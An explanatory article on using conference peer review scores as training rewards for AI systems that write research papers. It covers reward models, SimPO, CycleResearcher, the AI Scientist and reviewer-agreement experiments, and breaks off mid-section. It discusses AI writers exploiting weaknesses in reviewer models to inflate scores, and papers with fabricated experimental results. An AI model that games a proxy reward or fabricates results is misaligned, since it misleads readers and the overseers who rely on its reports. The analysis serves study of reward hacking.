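# Peer review scores as a reward signal for AI-generated research

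## What review scores are and why they are used as a reward

In peer review, experts in a field judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, where most new work appears at conferences, each expert also gives the paper a number, called the review score. Conference organisers use these scores to help choose which papers to accept. Developers of AI systems that carry out research and write it up also use them, training the systems or choosing among their drafts to make the score as high as possible. This makes sense if papers with higher scores tend to be better research, even when a machine produced them in order to score well.

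### How a conference reviews a paper

Most of the evidence comes from two conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Both run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website that stores submissions, reviews, authors' replies and decisions. The details change from year to year, but the 2021 round of NeurIPS is fairly typical. Its programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), described it in detail in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

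Authors submitted 9,122 papers to NeurIPS by late May, with their names removed. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers each reviewed an assigned set. When authors first saw the reviews, on 3 August, 99.7% of submissions had at least three. Authors had a week to respond, and then reviewers discussed the paper and could revise their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighed the reviews and the response, wrote a summary called a meta-review and recommended acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs compared these recommendations to keep standards consistent across area chairs, and helped the programme chairs make the final decisions. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 papers, or 25.6%.

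Review scores do not decide acceptance on their own. NeurIPS (2026) tells area chairs in its current handbook not to focus too much on the scores and to read the comments carefully instead. An area chair may even overrule a unanimous set of reviewers, with a justification as thorough as a full review. The score summarizes a written argument and is meant for someone who can also read that argument, but developers who use scores as a reward often leave the argument out.

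### What the numbers mean

The most important number on the form is the overall score, which sums up the reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject. NeurIPS used a ten-point scale through 2024. The labels below come from the 2021 form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reprint, and from NeurIPS's *2024 Reviewer Guidelines*.

| Overall score | Label in 2021 | Label in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Top 5% of accepted papers, seminal | Award quality |
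| 9 | Top 15% of accepted papers, strong accept | Very strong accept |
| 8 | Top 50% of accepted papers, clear accept | Strong accept |
| 7 | Good paper, accept | Accept |
| 6 | Marginally above the acceptance threshold | Weak accept |
| 5 | Marginally below the acceptance threshold | Borderline accept |
| 4 | OK but not good enough | Borderline reject |
| 3 | Clear rejection | Reject |
| 2 | Strong rejection | Strong reject |
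| 1 | Trivial or wrong | Very strong reject |

Review scores are ordered categories, and their labels don't imply that the steps between them are equal. At NeurIPS in 2021, the step from 5 to 6 moved a paper above the acceptance threshold, while the step from 8 to 9 separated good accepted papers from very good ones. Averaging the scores treats these steps as the same size. The meaning of a score can also change between years. A 5 was a weak vote against a paper in 2021 but a weak vote for it in 2024. In 2025, NeurIPS replaced the scale with a six-point one running from strong reject to strong accept, according to its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025). A developer who pools scores from several years therefore has to convert them to a common scale first.

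Each point on the 2024 scale also combined several judgments. For a 7, NeurIPS asked for technical solidity, high impact on at least one sub-area of AI (or somewhat less on several), a good evaluation, reproducibility and no unaddressed ethical problems. Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). NeurIPS introduced these scores to help area chairs understand the reasons behind the overall score. Since 2025 the criteria have been quality, clarity, significance and originality. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines explain quality mainly as technical soundness and well-supported claims, and significance partly as how likely others are to use or build on the work. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, but the current handbook warns area chairs that this number "may be more a measure of personality".

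### From a score to a reward

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce similar text. To make it better at a particular task through reinforcement learning, developers need a number, called the reward, that measures how well each attempt went. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters so that attempts with a high reward become more likely and attempts with a low reward become less likely. This repeats, often many thousands of times, and the reward is the procedure's only information about what the developers want.

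For many tasks, the reward can only come from human judgment, which is slow to collect. NeurIPS authors in 2021 waited more than nine weeks for their first reviews, so developers can't send every draft from a training run to a real committee. Instead, they usually train a second model, called a reward model, on past human judgments to predict how people would judge something new. In the simplest version for review scores, the developer takes the text *x* of each past paper and its score *s*, and fits a function *r* that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, (*r*(*x*) − *s*)². With enough data, the best such function gives the average score that reviewers award to papers like *x*. The reward therefore reflects anything that affects that average, including features of a paper that reviewers like for no good reason.

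Preference training starts from comparisons. People look at two outputs and pick the better one. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of their picking A over B depends only on the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and if output A's reward is 2 higher than output B's, A has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers can fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons and use it to train a language model with reinforcement learning, or they can train the language model directly to favor the preferred output in each pair. Review scores convert easily to this format, since any two papers with different scores make a pair.

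Best-of-*n* selection, also called rejection sampling, does not require training the system that writes the papers. That system produces *n* drafts, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The scorer may also be an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and writes a full review with scores. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system, CycleResearcher, in which a model trained to mimic reviewers' scores supplies the reward for a model that writes papers.

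### Why developers turn to reviews

A proof checker can check a formal proof line by line, and tests can show whether code returns the right outputs. Tests miss bugs, and most mathematicians don't write formal proofs. But where such a check exists, it takes little compute and returns the same result every time, so a developer can run it on every attempt.

Some parts of a research paper can be checked directly, for instance by rerunning the code, but the paper as a whole can't. ICLR's organisers explain why in a post on their submission policies for 2027. They separate correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) from significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). They call correctness mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and they call significance entirely subjective, a matter of a research community's collective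 taste. They add that the true impact of a piece of work often becomes clear only years later, which is too late for it to serve as a reward during training.

Reviews provide a verdict on a paper within months. Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025) make the fullest case for using them, in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*. They argue that a shortage of good supervision at scale is a major bottleneck in building and testing AI research assistants. It is hard to judge whether a system has proposed a promising idea, especially for crowd workers with no training in the field. OpenReview holds scored judgments by people who have that training. They count more than 36,000 reviewed submissions and over 100,000 reviews from ICLR alone between 2017 and 2025. By comparison, two datasets they list of human preferences for training language models hold 60,000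 and 170,000 comparisons, mostly from people with less expertise.

The record has grown quickly since. In its retrospective on the 2026 round, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews, close to four reviews per paper. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR makes all its review data public, including reviews of rejected papers, while NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers and of only those rejected papers whose authors agree. A reward model trained on NeurIPS reviews alone would therefore have few examples of rejected papers.

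Review scores may not always reflect the judgement of a human expert, because some reviews appear to be written by AI. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 using labels from an AI-text detector, which marked 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Bans don't seem to stop this. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a no-AI policy admitted to using a language model, as reported by Dudík (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. In the same experiment, reviewers under the ban gave almost the same scores as those allowed limited use, which is mildly reassuring, although rule-breaking in both groups makes the comparison less clear. The ICLR 2026 scores also record only reviewers' first impressions, because the organisers reset every score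 to its value before the authors' response after a leak of reviewers' identities led to threats and attempts at collusion.

Even so, review scores carry information. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021, they disagreed on 23.0% of them, whereas random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. Baumann and colleagues found that a random accepted paper from ICLR 2026 has a higher average human score than a random rejected one about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure slightly overstates how informative the scores are, because the area chairs saw them before deciding. For scores from AI-generated reviews of the same papers, the figure was 71%.

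A better reward signal is also hard to find at the same price. Citations take years to accumulate, and replication means paying someone to redo much of the work. Reviewers have already assessed tens of thousands of papers, unpaid, and their reviews and scores can be downloaded. Sun and colleagues consider the objection that reviews are too inconsistent to learn from, and reply that a model can learn from the disagreement itself. That seems right for a model meant to explain or predict a debate among reviewers, but the reply is less helpful when a developer reduces the debate to one number and optimizes a system to raise it.

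### When the measure becomes the target

A review score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for research quality. In past data the two go together to some extent, partly because of how people usually write papers. But Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose that careful research groups run more experiments and so write longer results sections, and that reviewers come to trust long results sections. That habit is sensible for ordinary submissions, but a system rewarded for its review scores can produce a long results section without doing careful research.

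Human researchers also want high scores, because universities and funders use publication to decide on jobs, tenure and grants, and they have always written with reviewers in mind. But a person writes a limited number of papers, usually understands what is in them, and has a reputation to protect. ICLR publishes the author names for every paper at the end of the process, including rejected ones, and its organisers say this matters more now that AI tools can produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who can't verify the claims in them. A training run can put thousands of drafts through a reward model without risking anyone's reputation.

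Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much one can optimise a proxy before it fails. The limit may differ a good deal between picking the best of four drafts and training a system for weeks on the same score. Reviewers produced these scores to help organisers choose among papers that people had mostly written in good faith. When a system writes a paper to raise its scores, how informative those scores remain depends on what reviewers reward and how much of the paper they check.

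## How reviews are turned into a reward for research systems

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail every step of turning reviews into a reward. A model called CycleResearcher writes papers, and a reward model called CycleReviewer scores them. Both are based on open models that are now more than two years old, but the procedure is still a good guide to how such systems work.

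### Training the reviewer

Weng and colleagues collected 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with more than 16,000 reviews. Each record held the text of the paper, the reviewers' comments, their overall scores, and their criterion scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. The researchers set 782 papers aside for testing and used 4,189 to fine-tune Mistral-Large-2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a narrower set of examples.)

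For each new paper, CycleReviewer writes several reviews, in order from harshest to most favourable, and then a senior reviewer's summary and verdict. The reward is the average of the reviews' overall scores. The comments and criterion scores do not directly affect it.

Nobody knows the true quality of a paper, so Weng and colleagues used the average of other reviewers' scores as a stand-in. Human reviewers' scores differed from the average of the remaining reviewers' scores by 1.16 points on average, and CycleReviewer's by 0.92. (The abstract reports a 26.89% improvement, but these two figures give about 21%.) CycleReviewer predicted the final decision correctly for 74.24% of papers, compared with 75.40% for individual reviewers and 52.58% for GPT-4o, which had no special training on reviews.

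### Training the writer

CycleResearcher was first trained to imitate 12,696 accepted papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and other large conferences, published between 2022 and 2024. It takes a list of references with their abstracts and writes an outline, then a full paper, including an experimental design, results and a conclusion.

Weng and colleagues required the model to fabricate the experimental results in its drafts "to accelerate training", because running real experiments for thousands of drafts would have been slow. They say so repeatedly in the paper. A draft could therefore earn a higher score by describing a better finding, but the reward could not teach the model to obtain one by experiment.

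The next stage used the reference lists of 4,152 recent machine-learning papers. CycleResearcher wrote three papers from each list, and CycleReviewer scored them. The highest-scoring paper became the preferred example, the lowest-scoring one became the rejected example, and the middle one was not used. Each round trained CycleResearcher on a third of the data, and the updated model then wrote the drafts for the next round. CycleReviewer stayed the same throughout.

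The training method, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), works directly on these pairs. Let *x* be the reference list, *W* the winning paper and *L* the losing one. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model would produce paper *y* from that list, and |*y*| for the paper's length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model handles. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

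*a*(*y*) = (β / |*y*|) · log π(*y* | *x*)

loss = −log σ(*a*(*W*) − *a*(*L*) − γ) − λ · log π(*W* | *x*)

*a*(*y*) measures how readily the model writes a given paper. Any long text has a tiny probability simply because it has many tokens, so SimPO divides by the length to get an average per token. The constant β sets the scale. The difference *a*(*W*) − *a*(*L*) is the winner's lead over the loser, and γ is the margin that this lead has to exceed. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with *a* in place of the reward. When the lead equals the margin, the first part of the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the lead is 2 above the margin and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 below.

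The last part, weighted by λ, rewards the model for making the winning paper more likely. Without it, the model can widen the winning paper's lead by making the losing paper very unlikely, even if the winning paper becomes less likely too. When Weng and colleagues left this part out, the model began to repeat itself and make serious errors, and its average score from CycleReviewer dropped from 5.36 to 4.91.

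The review scores only decide which paper counts as *W* and which as *L* in the formula, so a pair scored 5.5 and 5.25 is treated the same as a pair scored 7 and 4. The three drafts came from the same model and references, with fairly low sampling randomness, so many were probably close in quality. When they were, a small quirk of CycleReviewer could decide which one the writer was trained to favor.

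### Simulated scores and human scores

Weng and colleagues reported most of their results for the smallest version of CycleResearcher, which has 12 billion parameters. They compared its papers with papers written by people and papers from the 2024 version of the AI Scientist, an automated system that, unlike CycleResearcher, runs its own experiments.

| Papers | Average overall score from CycleReviewer | Average overall score from people |
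| --- | --- | --- |
| CycleResearcher after imitation only | 5.12 | not measured |
| CycleResearcher after preference training | 5.36 | not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist, 2024 version | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| Preprints by human authors | 5.24 | not measured |
| Accepted papers by human authors | 5.69 | 6.4 |

Preference training raised the simulated score by 0.24 points. Picking the best of 100 drafts raised it by another 1.66 points, about seven times as much, without changing the model. CycleReviewer gave the selected papers a score of 7.02, well above the average for accepted conference papers, but it had also used these scores to select them.

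Three experts in natural language processing, all experienced reviewers, then graded papers under the ICLR 2024 guidelines. Each read ten of CycleResearcher's best-of-100 papers and ten from the AI Scientist. They gave the CycleResearcher papers an average of 4.8. CycleReviewer tends to give accepted papers lower scores than people do, so the fairest comparison is probably with the scores each kind of reviewer gives accepted papers. CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above that level, and the experts scored them 1.6 points below it, a difference of almost three points on a ten-point scale.

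On the four-point criterion scales, the experts gave CycleResearcher's papers 2.8 for presentation, 2.6 for soundness and 2.2 for contribution. The invented results don't seem to explain this order, since the AI Scientist's papers had real experiments and their scores fell in the same order (2.6, 2.2 and 1.8). Both systems seem to have been better at writing in the style of a machine-learning paper than at finding something worth reporting. The fabrication had much less effect on CycleReviewer's scores. It gave CycleResearcher's unselected drafts 2.71 for soundness and preprints by human authors 2.70.

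The gap shows that 7.02 greatly overstated these experts' opinion of the papers. The best of 100 drafts may still have been better than a typical one, but the experts graded no unselected drafts for comparison. Some drop was also likely from chance alone, because the highest of 100 imperfect scores is usually inflated by luck. CycleReviewer did rank the two automated systems in the same order as the experts.

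The human test was also small. It covered between 10 and 30 CycleResearcher papers, depending on whether the experts reviewed any of the same papers, and Weng and colleagues give no margin of error. The 6.4 for accepted papers came from the original ICLR reviewers, not from the three experts. The experts were told to look critically at the experimental design and flag flaws, which may have made them stricter, but they would have to be much stricter to account for a gap of three points.

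The simulated acceptance rate is harder to interpret. The paper reports it as 31.07% in the introduction and 35.13% in the main results, with the same average score of 5.36 both times, and doesn't explain the difference. The rate was 29.80% before preference training, so training raised it by either 1.3 or 5.3 percentage points, as judged by CycleReviewer.

Weng and colleagues recognized that CycleResearcher could be exploiting weaknesses in CycleReviewer, for instance by repeating superficial patterns that it scored highly, so they trained a second reviewer on the 782 papers they had held back. The second reviewer gave CycleResearcher's drafts an average of 5.29, compared with CycleReviewer's 5.36, which they took as a sign of "genuine research capabilities". The test makes it less likely that CycleResearcher had learned the quirks of one particular model. But the second reviewer started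 from the same base model and was trained on reviews from the same conference, so it would have picked up many of the same biases. The test also used ordinary drafts, not the best-of-100 papers, where the large gap appeared.

### What later systems changed

Much of the work since 2024 has gone into the reviewer. *ReviewRL* (2025) describes a reviewer trained by reinforcement learning, on the reasoning that a review has no answer key but its rating does have something to match, namely the average human score. The reward combines closeness to that average with another model's judgement of the review's depth. *ProReviewer* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the part that depends on the score:

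reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted score − average human score| / 9)

The 9 is the width of the 1-to-10 scale. A prediction that is one point off gets 0.89. This is generous, because a reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would get at least 0.78 on any paper with a human average between 3 and 7, and most papers fall in that range. ProReviewer's full reward has other components, including one for criticism that refers to specific content in the paper, so a constant answer wouldn't get the maximum.

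*ReviewGuard* (2026) uses citations as the target instead of reviewers' ratings. The model receives a bonus when it gives a high rating to a paper with more than 150 citations. The counts are not adjusted for research area, year or venue, so older papers in popular fields have an advantage.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, assembled 184,857 pairs of reviews and authors' replies from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML and deliberately left out the numerical ratings. OpenReview usually shows the reviewer's final score after the discussion, while the comments often date from before it. A review written to support a 4 can therefore appear with a 6. Their reward depends on how close the generated review is in meaning to an expert's and on whether its citations match papers the system retrieved. The mismatch between comments and scores probably affects CycleReviewer too,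 since it learned to write both together.

In *AppliedScientist* (2026), the writer receives the reviewer's comments as well as its scores, and revises the same paper up to five times. The developers tested their reviewer before trusting any improvement because, they say, a stronger writer doesn't make the loop reliable if the reviewer "consistently rewards the wrong changes". For evaluation, they also obtained separate reviews that the writer never saw, a safeguard that CycleResearcher's score of 7.02 lacked.

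### The AI Scientist and its Automated Reviewer

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the current version of the AI Scientist, the best-known system in this area. The system proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, writes up the results and reviews the finished paper. Its developers used review scores to compare versions of the system rather than to train it. They found that papers scored higher with newer language models and with more computing power per paper.

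The scores come from the Automated Reviewer, which is OpenAI's o4-mini model with a prompt containing the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The model writes five reviews, then combines them into a decision in the role of an area chair. Unlike CycleReviewer, it had no extra training on past reviews.

Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on ICLR decisions using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers it also accepts and the share of rejected papers it also rejects. Random guessing gives about 50%. The Automated Reviewer reached 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, but some of those papers and their decisions may have been in the training data of its underlying model, o4-mini. On papers from 2025, after o4-mini's training had ended, it reached 66%. The figure for human reviewers was also 66%.

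Sakana AI, which employs several of the developers, concluded that the Automated Reviewer is "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new AI papers. However, the figure for human reviewers measures how well one committee's decisions predicted another's in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The Automated Reviewer's figure measures how well it predicted official decisions at ICLR, on different papers and with a higher acceptance rate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact" and say no better one was available. *GUIDE* (2025), which describes a system that gives advice on research ideas, uses the same NeurIPS baseline and calls it a rough reference for the same reason.

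The errors behind the two averages are also quite different.

| | NeurIPS committee, 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The human NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. These errors may be about equally bad for a conference, but wrongly accepting papers matters more when a system writes mostly weak drafts. If 10 of its 100 drafts deserve acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 good drafts and 40 bad ones at its error rates for 2017–2024. The NeurIPS committee would accept about 5 good drafts and 15 bad ones at its own rates.

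Lu and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the Automated Reviewer than for people, 0.62 against 0.49. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it tends to be higher when a larger share of the test papers are acceptable. Random decisions scored 0.47 on the older ICLR papers, almost the same as the human figure from NeurIPS, so this comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better.

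The quality of an automated reviewer also depends heavily on the underlying model. When GUIDE's developers ran an earlier version of the AI Scientist's reviewer with three other language models, its accuracy ranged from 40.7% to 61.2%. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the earlier reviewer rejected all seven papers the AI Scientist had produced. Its reviews often criticized the use of only one small dataset, which the testers had supplied. So that version was not simply approving its own system's output, although the testers thought its reviews lacked depth.

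Human reviewers have also scored papers generated by The AI Scientist. With permission from the organisers, its developers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three got scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The developers withdrew it, as planned. The other two fell short of acceptance.

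This was a real success for a paper that no person had edited, and unlike CycleResearcher's papers, it reported experiments that the system had run. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would include at least one acceptance about 97% of the time. People had also picked the most promising output at each stage, checking that the code ran and carried out the proposed idea. The developers themselves judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The 6.33 is therefore decent evidence that the AI Scientist could write an acceptable workshop paper in 2025, but it is very little evidence about the Automated Reviewer, which had no reported role in choosing that paper.

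### What it means to match a human reviewer

Claims that an automated reviewer is as accurate as a person usually mean that it predicts other reviewers' scores or decisions about as well as a person does. Individual reviewers predict each other poorly, so matching their accuracy is not very impressive.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that each score is *q* + *e*, where *q* is the average that a large number of reviewers would give the paper. The other part, *e*, is reviewer noise, which is particular to one reviewer and averages out over many. The correlation between two reviewers of the same paper is then

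ρ = Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*e*))

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. A human reviewer's average squared error in estimating *q* is Var(*e*). Now take a program that ignores the paper and always gives the average score for the conference. Its squared error is Var(*q*). The program beats the human reviewer whenever Var(*q*) is smaller than Var(*e*), which is the same as ρ being below 0.5.

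Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between pairs of human reviewers across ICLR 2026. For ICLR 2025, *Tech Overview*, the technical notes for Jiang and Ng's free online reviewing tool, reports 0.41. When reviewers agree this little, a program that never looked at the paper could probably also achieve a lower error than a human reviewer. CycleReviewer's lower error therefore doesn't show that it judges papers better than a person. CycleReviewer clearly does more than such a program, since its scores are spread out much as human scores are and it predicts decisions well above chance. But part of its advantage over individual reviewers comes from being less noisy.

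Under the same model, the correlation between an automated reviewer's scores and a single person's can't exceed √ρ, because even a reviewer that estimated *q* exactly couldn't predict that person's noise. This limit helps interpret the figures that Baumann and colleagues obtained when they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between their scores |
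| --- | --- |
| Automated and human | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 and human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human | 0.12 |
| Human and human, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.15 is low, but two people reviewing these papers agreed no better, and the ceiling was only about 0.37. Jiang and Ng found the same pattern with higher correlations. Their automated reviewer rates seven aspects of a paper and combines the ratings using weights fitted to 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. On 147 other submissions, its correlation with a human reviewer was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

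The results for the two years probably differ partly because public ICLR scores normally include changes reviewers made after reading each other's comments, whereas the 2026 scores predate the discussion. The two teams also used different kinds of correlation. In both years, the automated reviewer agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did, which is a reasonable standard for a second opinion on one paper.

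The agreement between the two automated reviewers is more worrying for their use as a reward. If GPT-5.1 and Claude agreed only because both were tracking the human consensus *q*, the figures in the table would imply a correlation between them of roughly 0.2, but the actual correlation was 0.49. With only 60 papers this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the two models share preferences that human reviewers don't. Some of these could reflect real insight into quality that people miss. They could also be shared bias, meaning common preferences unrelated to merit. Averaging over more automated reviewers would reduce individual noise but not shared bias.

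High agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent with each other than the two NeurIPS committees were, and treats consistency as a prerequisite for fair review. Its results also vary with the choice of models, and some pairs from different model families agreed less than a random baseline would.

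Models also gave higher scores than people in the ICLR 2026 sample. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Such differences don't affect correlation or best-of-*n* selection with a single scorer, because adding three points to every draft's score leaves the order unchanged. A developer who sets a fixed threshold, such as keeping every paper that scores at least 6, would have to correct for them.

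### AI-written reviews in the training data

Automated review scores have so far been judged against human ones, but this is becoming harder to justify as AI-written reviews enter the record. The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026 comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram makes a detector of AI-written text, so it has an interest in the result, but Baumann and colleagues found some independent support. They searched authors' comments for accusations that a particular review was AI-generated and confirmed 58 cases by hand. The detector had marked 50 of them as fully AI-generated and 2 as fully human.

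Baumann and colleagues analysed 14,174 papers from ICLR 2026 to see how well review scores predicted decisions. The detector marked at least one review as fully AI-generated for 8,108 of these papers, or 57%. A reward model trained on average scores from that year would therefore learn partly from other language models. If those models share a bias, the reward model will tend to learn it as though it were the taste of human experts.

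ICLR has tried to limit the damage to its own decisions. It required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it wrote. The organisers later ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, according to ICLR's retrospective. The area chairs could then consider this when judging a review's quality.

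A developer could do something similar and drop the flagged reviews before training. This leaves fewer scores to average for each paper, and it doesn't remove the influence of AI-written reviews on the decisions, because area chairs had read them. On papers with both human and AI-written reviews, Baumann and colleagues could rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 88% of the time using all the scores, compared with 82% using only the human scores. A model trained to predict acceptance would pick up some of that influence even if its training data contained no AI-written reviews. Older reviews contain less AI-written text, but a model trained only on them will lack information about later research. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that CycleReviewer has trouble judging whether newer papers are original because its knowledge cutoff is January 2024.

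## How far two groups of reviewers agree on the same paper

The human benchmark for automated reviewers comes from consistency experiments, in which two independent committees review the same papers. NeurIPS ran one in 2014 and another in 2021. Both times, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

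### The two NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They also split the reviewers randomly into two committees, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors wrote a separate response to each committee. Area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but reviewers didn't. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

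| 2014 | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. (The main text of the retrospective gives 25.0%, but the appendix has the right figure.) This was close to the predictions of Cortes (25%) and Lawrence (20%), and to the median forecast on a public prediction site (around 30%). The public reaction was mostly about the accepted papers, because each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers and only 22 were accepted by both.

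Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a larger version in 2021. They again duplicated about 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. This time the committees did not know about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before the reviews came out, when 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review. The table shows the recommendations for both copies. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a small number as spotlights or oral presentations.

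| 2021 | Second copy: oral | Second copy: spotlight | Second copy: poster | Second copy: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First copy: oral | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| First copy: spotlight | 0 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| First copy: poster | 2 | 7 | 74 | 94 |
| First copy: rejected | 0 | 13 | 83 | 462 |

Both committees accepted 99 of the 882 papers and both rejected 462. They disagreed on 203 (23.0% of the 882). Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the reviews.

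Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that a withdrawn paper can't produce a split decision. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees in 2021 split on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. This is the better figure to compare with the 25.9% from 2014, which also covered only papers that completed the process. The committees accepted an average of 26.2% of papers in both years, so the two experiments had almost the same results.

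The 2021 organisers had asked authors to answer each set of reviews independently, but some didn't. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. NeurIPS accepted just two of those papers, so failing to answer one set of reviews can explain very few of the cases where the committees disagreed. Other authors may have answered both sets but put more work into one. Uneven effort would tend to increase disagreement between the committees, so the real disagreement may be a little lower than measured. The duplicated papers also had a slightly lower acceptance rate, at 22.7% per copy compared with 25.8% for papers outside the experiment.

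### Why "23%" and "half" describe the same result

In the 2021 experiment, each committee accepted about 23 of every 100 papers. They agreed on about 11 of these, and each accepted another 11 or 12 that the other rejected. The committees therefore disagreed on about 23% of all papers, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The first figure is lower because it is a share of all papers, including those that both committees rejected.

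In general, let *d* be the share of papers on which the committees split and *a* their average acceptance rate. Every split paper has exactly one acceptance, and the two committees together hand out 2*a* acceptances per paper. So the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected is

*d* / (2*a*) = 203 / 401 = 50.6%

The remaining 49.4% is the accept precision, the share of papers accepted by one committee that a second committee would also accept. In 2014, accept precision was 44 out of 87, or 50.6%. Accounts of both experiments therefore include the figure 50.6%, but with opposite meanings, which Huang warns are easy to mix up.

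If two committees accepted papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate, *a*, they would disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) = 35.1% of papers, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees did about a third better than chance on both measures. Rejections look more stable than acceptances. If withdrawals count as rejections, a second committee would have accepted 14.9% of rejected papers in 2021 and 17.5% in 2014.

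Scores agreed rather better than decisions. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021. This is compatible with half the list changing. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee takes its top 23%, a correlation of 0.55 gives an accept precision of about 49%. Many papers lie close to the cutoff, and a fairly small difference in score is enough to move them across it. (How agreement changes with a stricter cutoff is a separate question, taken up later.)

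The 2014 figure for accept precision is very uncertain because it is based on fewer than 45 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%. Huang's range for 2021 is much narrower, at 43% to 55%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that reviewing had become noisier while annual submissions grew more than fivefold. Their reading is fair, but the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

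### How much of a score is one reviewer's opinion

Cortes and Lawrence also looked for the source of the disagreement in the individual scores. They had about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers, most of whom had reviewed four papers, which made it possible to tell a harsh reviewer from a weak paper. In their model, each score is the sum of three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *e*

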